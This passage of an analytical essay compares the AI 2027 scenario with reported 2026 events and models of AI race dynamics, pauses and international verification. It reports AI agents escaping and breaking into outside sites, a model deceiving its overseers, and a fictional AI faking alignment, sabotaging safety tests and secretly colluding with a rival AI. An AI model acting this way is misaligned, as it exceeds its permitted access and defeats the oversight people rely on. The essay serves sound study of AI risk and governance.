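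Stopping a single job is also much easier than stopping a project. After the incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened, even though that run already penalised such behaviour, and planned a new one with more alignment measures. This response was more cautious than OpenBrain's retraining of Agent-4 in the race ending, although OpenAI rated this incident as less serious than the earlier ones.

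KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first, in August, lasted two weeks and followed the Hugging Face break-in. Right after the break-in, OpenAI also stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before restarting it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case, in which a model built for long tasks failed during staff testing in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored access for limited use.

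OpenAI has sometimes acted before it had proof. In early August, it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It tightened security and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work that did not meet the stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, so the company did not have to decide during a crisis whether reaching that level mattered. A similar rule for deception would be harder to write, because developers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its intentions.

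OpenAI did stop several times, but in most cases it could identify a weakness, work on it and resume within weeks, which is close to what Shlegeris predicted. OpenAI reported that the pauses brought considerable costs and delayed its research, and it estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Still, ChatGPT kept running for the public throughout the September pause, and OpenAI never had to give up an AI that did most of its research. OpenBrain would have to give up such an AI, and it has no specific weakness to fix.

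### Pressure from staff, the public and governments

On paper, OpenAI in 2026 makes these decisions much as OpenBrain does before the leak. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has no equivalent of the Oversight Committee, on which government officials have a vote.

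Pressure from outsiders and employees still seems to have had some effect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a staff meeting that a voluntary pause with rival companies was possible. By then, employees had resigned, and warnings from former researchers had spread widely online. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Slower research might have eased that shortage, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Altman's interest in a pause came from public concern. The White House in AI 2027 also has mixed motives when it sets up its committee.

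Later that month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Researchers can therefore delay a release, but the company can still use the model internally, and Agent-4 is dangerous because of its internal use.

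In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Employees have influence partly because the companies still need them. OpenBrain's employees can still save the chief executive's job by protesting, but a threat to resign over Agent-4 would no longer slow the research much, because AIs do most of it.

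Governments cannot respond to a problem until they learn of it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. If officials in AI 2027 heard about the first warning signs three months late, they would find out in December 2027, when many senior members of the American government are already taking advice from Agent-5.

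## How a close rival changes the choice

The case for keeping Agent-4 in use depends mostly on DeepCent, which is two months behind OpenBrain. Each week of caution shortens that lead. Without a close rival, OpenBrain could shelve Agent-4 for a year and lose little except money and time.

### The lead as a budget

A company can treat its lead as a budget to spend on caution. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's budget looks small. Its lead shrinks from six months in mid-2026 to two in August 2027, partly because of the stolen Agent-2 and partly because the Chinese government merges the country's best AI researchers into one project around DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the two companies these resources that month:

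| | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power | 20% | 10% |
| Research multiplier | 25 | 10 |

Like the response window, this lead is better measured in research progress than in months. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, averaging about 16, so in those two months the company makes about 2.7 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Its six-month lead in mid-2026, at a multiplier of about 1.5, amounted to only nine months of progress. Although the lead has shrunk from six months to two, DeepCent now has more than three times as much research to catch up on.

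If OpenBrain stops completely, the time until DeepCent draws level is

T = G ÷ m

where G is the gap in years of ordinary research and m is the rival's multiplier. With G = 2.7 and m = 10, T is 0.27 years, or a little over three months.

This calculation makes several simplifications:

- It holds DeepCent's multiplier at 10. If DeepCent instead sped up from 10 to 25, as OpenBrain did, it would catch up in two months.
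- It assumes that a year of ordinary research is worth the same in both companies. The multiplier compares a company with itself without AI, and DeepCent has half as many chips, so its ordinary year probably produces less. That would give OpenBrain longer.
- It assumes that DeepCent learns nothing from OpenBrain. A follower that knows which ideas worked, from spies or from published results, can skip the failures, which would give OpenBrain less time.

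A company can also slow down without stopping. If OpenBrain kept working at a multiplier of 5, DeepCent would close the gap at the difference between their speeds, and OpenBrain's lead would last six and a half months. At a multiplier of 10, the lead would not shrink. OpenBrain could therefore give up more than half of its August speed and stay ahead as long as DeepCent did not accelerate.

### Whether the story's dates fit

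In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 in October and has lost its lead by December. By October, Agent-4 has raised OpenBrain's multiplier to 70. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no figure for DeepCent that month, but a company two months behind should be about where OpenBrain was in August, at 25. The gap is about 7.3 years of research. If OpenBrain stopped research entirely, DeepCent would close the gap in three and a half months at a multiplier of 25, or in two months if it accelerated as OpenBrain had. DeepCent would therefore catch up between December and late January, which puts the story's date at the early end of the range.

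However, OpenBrain does not pause. It spends October training Safer-1, which has a multiplier of only 20, lower than OpenBrain's multiplier in August. A pause would have reduced the lead by one day for each day it lasted, but replacing Agent-4 with a weaker system eliminates the lead immediately, at least as measured by the AI that the company can use.

OpenBrain then has to make up the lost progress, and Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4 in January. By December, American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by about 25%. At that pace, DeepCent would need 2.7 months to repeat what OpenBrain did between August and October, and would reach the same level around the end of the year. The two companies would reach that level within weeks of each other, which fits the story well.

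The race ending fits less well. DeepCent falls from two months behind OpenBrain in October to three months behind in November, so it makes almost no progress along OpenBrain's path that month. Rounding could explain much of this. If it doesn't, DeepCent is much slower in the race ending than in the slowdown ending, and OpenBrain could have paused for longer than the story allows.

### How OpenBrain regains its lead

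OpenBrain recovers by adding to its budget in two ways. In November, just before the companies draw level, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national security. The government shuts down the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. (The United States has about 70%, but the rest is scattered among small sites, needed for critical work or too hard to secure.)

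Research speed rises more slowly than the number of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that research would run at 40% of its usual speed with a tenth of the chips. If the same relationship holds when chips are added, two and a half times as many would make OpenBrain about 1.4 times faster. A review of AI 2027 in *Inference Magazine* quotes a higher guess from Sholto Douglas, that Google DeepMind's Gemini programme might have gone five times faster with ten times the computing power. At that rate, the takeover would make OpenBrain 1.9 times faster.

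Sabotage is the other addition to the budget. By February 2028, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent are slowing it by 40%, so work that would have taken three months takes five. One of these precautions is testing each dataset many times in case somebody has tampered with it.

In February, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. If DeepCent's figure already includes the effect of the sabotage, each month of work gives OpenBrain enough of a lead to stop for about 10 days. If the 40% reduction from sabotage still has to be applied, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90, and each month of work gives OpenBrain enough of a lead to stop for about five weeks.

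Both methods have drawbacks. The government can take over the American rivals only once, since none are left afterwards. The takeover works in the story because the companies' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments, and they get positions in the merged organisation. White House officials have the plan ready in August but don't use it until November, when the lead is nearly gone. If they had used it in September, the safety team would have had a larger budget before anybody had to vote.

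Sabotage gives the rival a reason to retaliate. By December, China fears that America will build an insurmountable lead and considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

### When slowing down is the better bet

The committee has to compare the risk of trusting Agent-4 with the risk of losing to DeepCent. The comparison depends on four beliefs:

- **p** is the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned.
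- **q** is the chance that slowing down lets DeepCent win the race.
- **r** is the chance that DeepCent's AI is misaligned too.
- **L** is how bad it would be for DeepCent to win with an AI that obeys it. On this scale, 0 is as good as a safe American victory and 100% is as bad as an AI takeover.

Suppose that OpenBrain is certain to win if it continues, that a misaligned AI always takes over once its maker wins, and that slowing down repairs the AI as long as OpenBrain still wins. The expected loss from continuing is then p. The expected loss from slowing down is q × (r + (1 − r) × L), because things go badly only if DeepCent wins, and then either its AI takes over or DeepCent controls it. Slowing down is better when

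p > q × (r + (1 − r) × L).

With q, r and L all at 50%, the threshold is 37.5%. The earlier example, with three anomalies and a 10% chance of a shared fault, gave a 37% chance that Agent-4 was deceptive. Committee members who accepted all these numbers would find the two options almost equally good, and a small disagreement about any of the numbers could produce a 6–4 vote either way.

This table changes one belief at a time and leaves the other two at 50%:

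| Belief | Threshold if the belief is 10% | Threshold if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down lets DeepCent win (q) | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepCent's AI is misaligned (r) | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| How bad a DeepCent victory would be (L) | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The chance of losing the race matters most by far, because it multiplies everything else. It is also the belief the catch-up formula can inform. A two-week halt would use up only a small part of a two-month lead. If the halt carried a 5% chance of losing the race, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of misalignment was above about 4%. A committee that isn't ready to give up Agent-4 for good could still have strong grounds to switch it off for two weeks and investigate.

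The order changes for somebody who starts with different beliefs. If r and L are both 10% and q is 50%, the threshold is 9.5%. Raising q to 90% lifts the threshold only to about 17%, while raising either r or L to 90% lifts it to about 46%. So if a person thinks a Chinese victory would be fairly harmless, evidence that it would be terrible raises their threshold more than evidence that it is likely.

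The possibility that DeepCent's AI is misaligned is a reason to continue, because it makes losing the race worse. But it also weakens the usual argument about Chinese power. China gains no control over the future if its own AI takes over, so at r = 100%, L makes no difference.

The risks of misalignment in the two companies' AIs are probably linked. DeepCent builds on the stolen Agent-2 and has even less expertise in alignment. It suspects that its AI has the same problem as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that seems good enough to everyone present. Evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned should therefore raise r as well as p. Suppose the two chances are always equal, with q and L still at 50%. Each percentage point added to both chances then adds a full point to the expected loss from continuing but only a quarter of a point to the loss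 from slowing down, so evidence of a shared flaw still favors slowing down. The threshold falls slightly, to 33%.

In some respects, the formula favors slowing down more than the real choice would. If a misaligned Agent-4 had only a 50% chance of taking over, because monitors might still catch it, the threshold would double to 75%. If slowing down repaired the AI only half the time, the threshold would rise from 37.5% to 50%. But OpenBrain might lose the race even if it continued, which would lower the threshold.

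OpenBrain draws level with DeepCent in the slowdown ending and still wins, so q should be the chance of a lasting defeat rather than just parity. The *Inference Magazine* review questions whether a lead of this size would decide anything. It argues that the arms race in AI 2027 depends on small differences in AI research growing into very large ones, and on the leader turning its advantage into dominance over every other country. Nuclear deterrence might prevent such dominance. The reviewer also finds it very unrealistic that the Oversight Committee is jubilant at the chance to beat China, because serious officials would be frightened of a rival that thought it was about to lose its deterrent.

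If the reviewer is right, q and L are lower and the case for caution is stronger. But governments act on what they believe, and the reviewer accepts that the perception of a decisive advantage could be enough to start an arms race.

### Racing to the Precipice

A much older model reaches a similar result from the opposite direction. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much safety companies would choose if each knew that recklessness could win the race.

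In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that chooses 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster if it wins.

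Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the same quantity as L in the committee's choice.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has two options:

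1. It can let the leader win. The AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the second team, so this option is worth s × (1 − e).
2. It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win. This is worth about s − Δ.

The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as the second option is worth no more than the first. This holds when the leader's safety level, s, is at most Δ ÷ e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

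Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

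More rivals and more enmity make disaster more likely in this model, and so, more surprisingly, does more information. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. In AI 2027, both sides know the gap fairly well because of Chinese spying, and OpenBrain's leaders cite the two-month figure whenever anybody proposes a pause. In the model, however, when μ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if the teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

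Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. The takeover of OpenBrain's American rivals merges them by force. The sabotage works against merging because, although it lengthens the lead, it probably also increases enmity. How cautious the leader can be depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity.

In the model, every team understands the danger and deliberately chooses how much risk to take. OpenBrain does not behave like this in the race ending. Its lead grows to three months, which should give it more time for safety, but its leaders refuse a treaty because they are winning. They use none of the lead for caution because they don't believe that Agent-5 is dangerous. A longer lead makes it easier to be cautious, but leaders will be more cautious only if they already see a reason to be.

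### How close the real developers are

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is the clear leader. Its American competitors are even further behind than DeepCent, and in July 2027 they release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January. In the real world, no American company has such a lead in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

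China has not merged its AI companies around a single champion either. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. By the logic of Armstrong and colleagues, a race among that many teams is more dangerous than a race between two. But each Chinese company has only part of the country's chips, so perhaps none can accelerate as DeepCent does.

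Researchers mostly measure the gap with China by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and the strongest of which are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

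Other measures of the gap between open and closed models give different answers:

- Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 across many tests.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a larger gap in hacking ability, which matters a great deal if the companies are going to sabotage each other.
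- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. The gap is 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private.

The last result suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new problems, so public scores may make the race look closer than it is.

Public models are also an imperfect measure because the lead that matters in AI 2027 is between the systems that companies use internally, and Agent-4 is never released. If an American company's best internal model were five months ahead of its public one, and a Chinese company's only one month ahead, a public gap of three months would hide a real gap of seven. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, a month after o1, the OpenAI model it matched, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a comparable system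 for months. Raschka's method, which also uses only public models, puts R1 behind by 130 days.

The figure also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model replaced it. The comparison excludes China's best closed models. A test score also doesn't show how many copies of a model a company can run or how much the model speeds up research.

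### What a three-month lead would buy

A company tied with another has a budget of zero, because it falls behind as soon as it stops. Suppose the rival is certain to win if the company slows down, and the rival's AI is just as likely to be misaligned. By the formula above, slowing down alone is then never the better choice, however dangerous the AI is, because the rival takes the same risk and gets the reward.

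In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described this problem in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the American government to support work on tools that would let everyone slow down together. Real companies do sometimes accept a disadvantage on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Still, the tie between companies is a good reason for a government to impose the same limit on all of them, so that slowing down would reduce only their lead over foreign rivals.

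That gap can be compared with what particular limits would cost. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how far this and two smaller measures would delay progress:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
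| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The estimates for the waiting periods assume that these periods apply throughout the takeoff, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues during it.

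If the American lead is three months and China does not slow down, the longer waiting period would use up about two-thirds of the lead by the time a superhuman AI researcher arrived, and all of it before AI could do most office work. The 14-day waiting period would use up less than a third. This assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's, which is probably wrong. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close partly by evading export controls on chips and partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies that rely on distillation will slow down when they have less to copy, so the lead might last longer than calculated here.

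Anthropic thinks that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Others also expect the gap to grow, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. Amodei writes in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The lead Anthropic hopes for would be about long enough to allow that delay, while the lead Raschka measures would allow three months.

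Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more than any lead the United States has. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI before democracies do. They disagree partly about China, but also about how long the safety work will take. A longer lead might be enough for one year of work, but ten years would require an agreement that the rival also keeps, because no plausible lead is that long.

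## When rivals agree to stop together

If two rivals slow down together, neither loses ground to the other. But each would gain most by racing on while the other kept its promise, so each needs a way to verify that the other has slowed down. An agreement also has to leave both sides better off than the race would. Players and scenario writers have often tried to reach such agreements, usually late in the crisis and usually without success.

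### The record of Intelligence Rising

In *Intelligence Rising*, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the projects on a chart of possible technologies. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep their own choices secret. Radically transformative AI is at the top of the chart, and the designers compare its effect on society to that of farming and the steam engine. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

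*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. The games usually turned into races. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but often neglected it until the last turn. In quite a few games, the team in second place launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. Several teams often finished on the same turn, and a single unsafe system was then enough to make the outcome bad for everyone.

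Near the end, the prospect of losing the race often led the governments to negotiate, but with so little time left, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. In the few games where the players did agree to slow down or to develop AI jointly, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. The facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Cheating can be common even when each team is likely to comply. If each of four teams independently keeps its word 80% of the time, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them cheats.

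Facilitators in almost every game offered the team with a finished system the choice to delay using it, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Some teams did agree to pause before anybody had built such a system, and those games often avoided catastrophe.

These findings are the facilitators' impressions, not counts. The three facilitators filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Each reread the forms from their own games and listed the patterns they remembered. They then grouped their lists in a session led by a co-author who had not run any games. The facilitators also designed the game, ruled on the players' actions and helped write the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The rules partly explain some of the results. For example, the designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early,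 so it is not surprising that governments struggled to keep up.

The refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, because at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and they should have been more cautious than a typical executive. But a player who gambles in the last few minutes risks only a game, and the rules reward winning. The refusals are therefore better evidence of how tempting the last step is than of how often real leaders would take it.

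The players' portrayal of China deserves more doubt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players portrayed the Chinese government as more consistent than the American one and at least as careful about safety. But none of the in-person games took place in China, and most of the players were American or European. The facilitators say it is unclear whether players who felt confident in a role played it accurately.

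### Two games with opposite results

One participant in the AI Futures Project's tabletop game played two versions that differed mainly in which country's leaders were worried. In the first, the American government was much more competent, and much more concerned about AI takeover, than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the second, where the Chinese government was the competent and worried one and the Americans and their leading company behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life.

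The difference comes from what each side would get if the talks failed. In the first game, the United States would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, and China would probably lose. China was therefore happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, the leading country saw no danger, so China had nothing to offer it.

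Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning the race, the winner gets everything, and an AI takeover leaves both countries with nothing. An agreement removes the danger of a takeover and divides the future between them. Each government will accept only a share larger than what it expects to get by racing, so the United States will require a much larger share than its rival.

| | American estimate of takeover risk | Chinese estimate of takeover risk | American shares that both sides would accept |
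|---|---|---|---|
| Worried United States | 40% | 0% | 54% to 90% |
| Worried China | 0% | 40% | 90% to 94% |

In the first row, the United States expects 54% from racing (90% × 60%) and China expects 10%, which leaves 36 percentage points to bargain over. In the second, the United States expects 90% and China expects 6%, which leaves only four. If both sides also thought that the agreement had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, no division would satisfy them both in the second row, but the first would still leave 31 points. Persuading the leader that the danger is real therefore widens the room for agreement far more than persuading the follower does.

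The follower can also improve its position by making the race worse for the leader. If China could convince the United States that racing carried a 20% chance of a ruinous war, the American fallback in the second row would drop from 90% to 72%, and the two sides could bargain again. This is dangerous because the threat works only if China might carry it out.

The second game began about nine months before superintelligence. If each round represented three months, China had about three rounds in which to change American minds or catch up in computing power. Kokotajlo thought that the Chinese players could have pushed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try the game again. Two games are too few to show how much the late start mattered. The AI's goals also came from a random draw in each game, so luck, as well as American indifference, may have contributed to the AIs' victory.

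The second game also showed how a conflict could change the terms of a later deal. Non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most new chips, immediately became more important because a month of its output was now a larger fraction of the remaining computing power. A country that expects to control that output after a war has less reason to fear the strikes.

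### The failed talks in AI 2027

The countries in AI 2027 have several chances to agree. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October 2027, China joins European countries, India, Israel and Russia in calling for a pause. In the race ending, American leaders turn down a treaty because they are winning (second row of the table). By then Agent-5 has given them little reason to think the danger is real.

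In the slowdown ending, the Americans have seen proof that Agent-4 deceived them, and by December they have lost their lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the diplomats consider five options:

- doing nothing
- going to war
- pausing AI development
- merging the two countries' projects into one
- setting up an international regulator, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites

Both governments have been working on the technology to enforce an agreement, and their engineers think it would work. But neither government wants to appear to be giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology would stop the other from cheating, so they take no joint action. The United States tightens its export controls and requires its chips to carry devices that can report their location.

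This failure suggests that a frightening discovery may not be enough to produce a treaty. The American leaders now believe the danger is real, but they have five times as much computing power as China and expect to pull ahead again. In the calculation above, their estimate of the risk has risen, but they think their replacement AI has brought the risk back down.

In February 2028, the American AI, Safer-3, sets out three strategies for the president: hold back and let China win, race until the United States can defeat China, or make a deal. The president chooses to race, partly in the hope that if China goes to war, the two countries can still reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

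### The treaty that the AIs negotiate

When the two governments meet again in June 2028, they argue about whether China's AI, DeepCent-2, is safe. The American AI, by now Safer-4, strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The Americans offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, but the Chinese government suspects a trick. The Americans then offer tests that China could run itself. China has older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it is effectively in charge of security at the data centres where they ran.

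In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it is completely misaligned. The two AIs agree to divide space's resources in proportion to each side's power, so Safer-4 and its American partners get most of them. DeepCent-2 is willing to let Safer-4 do more or less what it likes with Earth, including China. The AIs also draft a public treaty so generous that both countries are glad to sign it. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the treaty.

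Neither AI trusts the other, so they jointly design a third AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run nothing else. Consensus-1's first priority is to enforce the treaty, whatever anyone later orders it to do. Both countries then replace their old chips in small steps, at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. The countries don't have to find every hidden chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the AIs on its own side.

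The treaty keeps the peace, but in 2030 China's AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government. Chinese inspectors can confirm that the Americans have installed the right chips, but they have no reliable way to find out whom their own AI is working for. A real treaty on computing power would have the same gap, because a country can comply fully while its own AI deceives it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reached a related conclusion from exercises that imagined much less advanced technology. Their facilitators came to think that an agreement to slow down is often not enough, and that rivals also need a guarantee that whoever builds the most powerful AI will let the others govern themselves. Otherwise, the country in second place may see the leader's success as a threat to its existence and attack first. The facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory with such a guarantee, but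 they say they don't know what would stop the winner from breaking its promise. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 is meant to solve this problem, but building it requires two superintelligences.

### What inspectors would have to check

Human negotiators would have to rely on simpler methods. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe four:

| Method | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Each side uses spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs | The other side could hide a run on a well-guarded site |
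| Switching off chips | Inspectors confirm that the declared chips are not running | It is very expensive, and over time it favours whichever side is better at hiding chips |
| Devices on the chips | Sealed hardware reports what each chip is doing, or blocks forbidden uses | Both sides have to design the devices together, watch their installation and keep inspecting them |
| Lie detection | Officials answer questions about whether their country is cheating | Nobody has a lie detector that works well, and politicians would not want one |

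The first two could start fairly quickly, because inspectors can tell whether a chip is off without knowing what secret work it used to do. The third method would be much easier to sustain for years, because both countries could go on using AI for medicine, business and safety research. But it takes much longer to set up. In the story, two superintelligences manage the chip replacement, and three months after the deal the new chips are still a minority. In AI 2027's race ending, people have only two or three months in total to respond. If nobody has designed and tested the devices before the crisis, the two countries will have to choose between turning off a large part of the world's AI computers and trusting each other.

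Each country would also assume that the other had kept some chips hidden. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this would not matter much at first, because a site with 5% of the original computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. But the survey behind their takeoff forecast led to estimates of 40% of the usual speed with a tenth of the chips and 22% with a thirtieth, which suggests that a site with 5% would work at nearly 30%.

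The two figures apply to slightly different situations. The survey question was about people who lose chips but keep all their colleagues. A secret project whose researchers are AIs has to run them on the same few chips it needs for experiments, so it loses both chips and researchers. Its speed would probably fall between the two estimates. That range is wide, and the project's speed determines how long a pause can safely last.

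### AI 2040: making the deal before the emergency

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040* to show what a timely agreement between countries would look like. In its recommended plan, Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Governments would then have more time to deal with misalignment, mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

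hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the main steps:

1. The United States and China, and then the rest of the world, declare all their AI computing power.
2. Everyone stops training new models. Chips can still run the existing ones, and inspectors check that they do nothing else.
3. The countries negotiate a permanent system, which takes a long time.
4. Training resumes under "total research transparency". The leading companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

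The quick, crude measure comes first and allows time to set up the more complicated one. This order fits what the failed talks in AI 2027 suggest about verification. Publishing the research also removes much of the reason to race, because no company can keep a discovery to itself. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost everything, the world almost completely stops making it smarter for a while. In 2040, if all goes well, people hand over control to AIs they have good reason to trust.

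The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country breaks the deal, the others can destroy its data centres, so that no country gains by cheating. In the second tabletop game, after missile strikes destroyed data centres, the contest over AI moved to the factories that could replace them. The same might happen if countries enforced this deal.

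Publishing all algorithms makes them available to secret projects too. The plan tries to limit this by getting more of its later progress from adding chips and less from better algorithms, because a secret project can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half for AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much computing power as all that research combined.

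If research slows in proportion to the number of chips, eleven years of covert work would equal about three weeks of the world's research before the deal. If it slows only as much as the survey implies, the covert project would complete about a year's worth, and some estimates put the whole takeoff at a year or less. This second figure is very rough, because the survey didn't cover shares of chips nearly as small as 0.5%. Some readers also worry that a small group could find a completely new design that needs few chips. The plan's defenders reply that such leaps have been rare and that a deal would not make them more likely.

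### How long the deal would have to last

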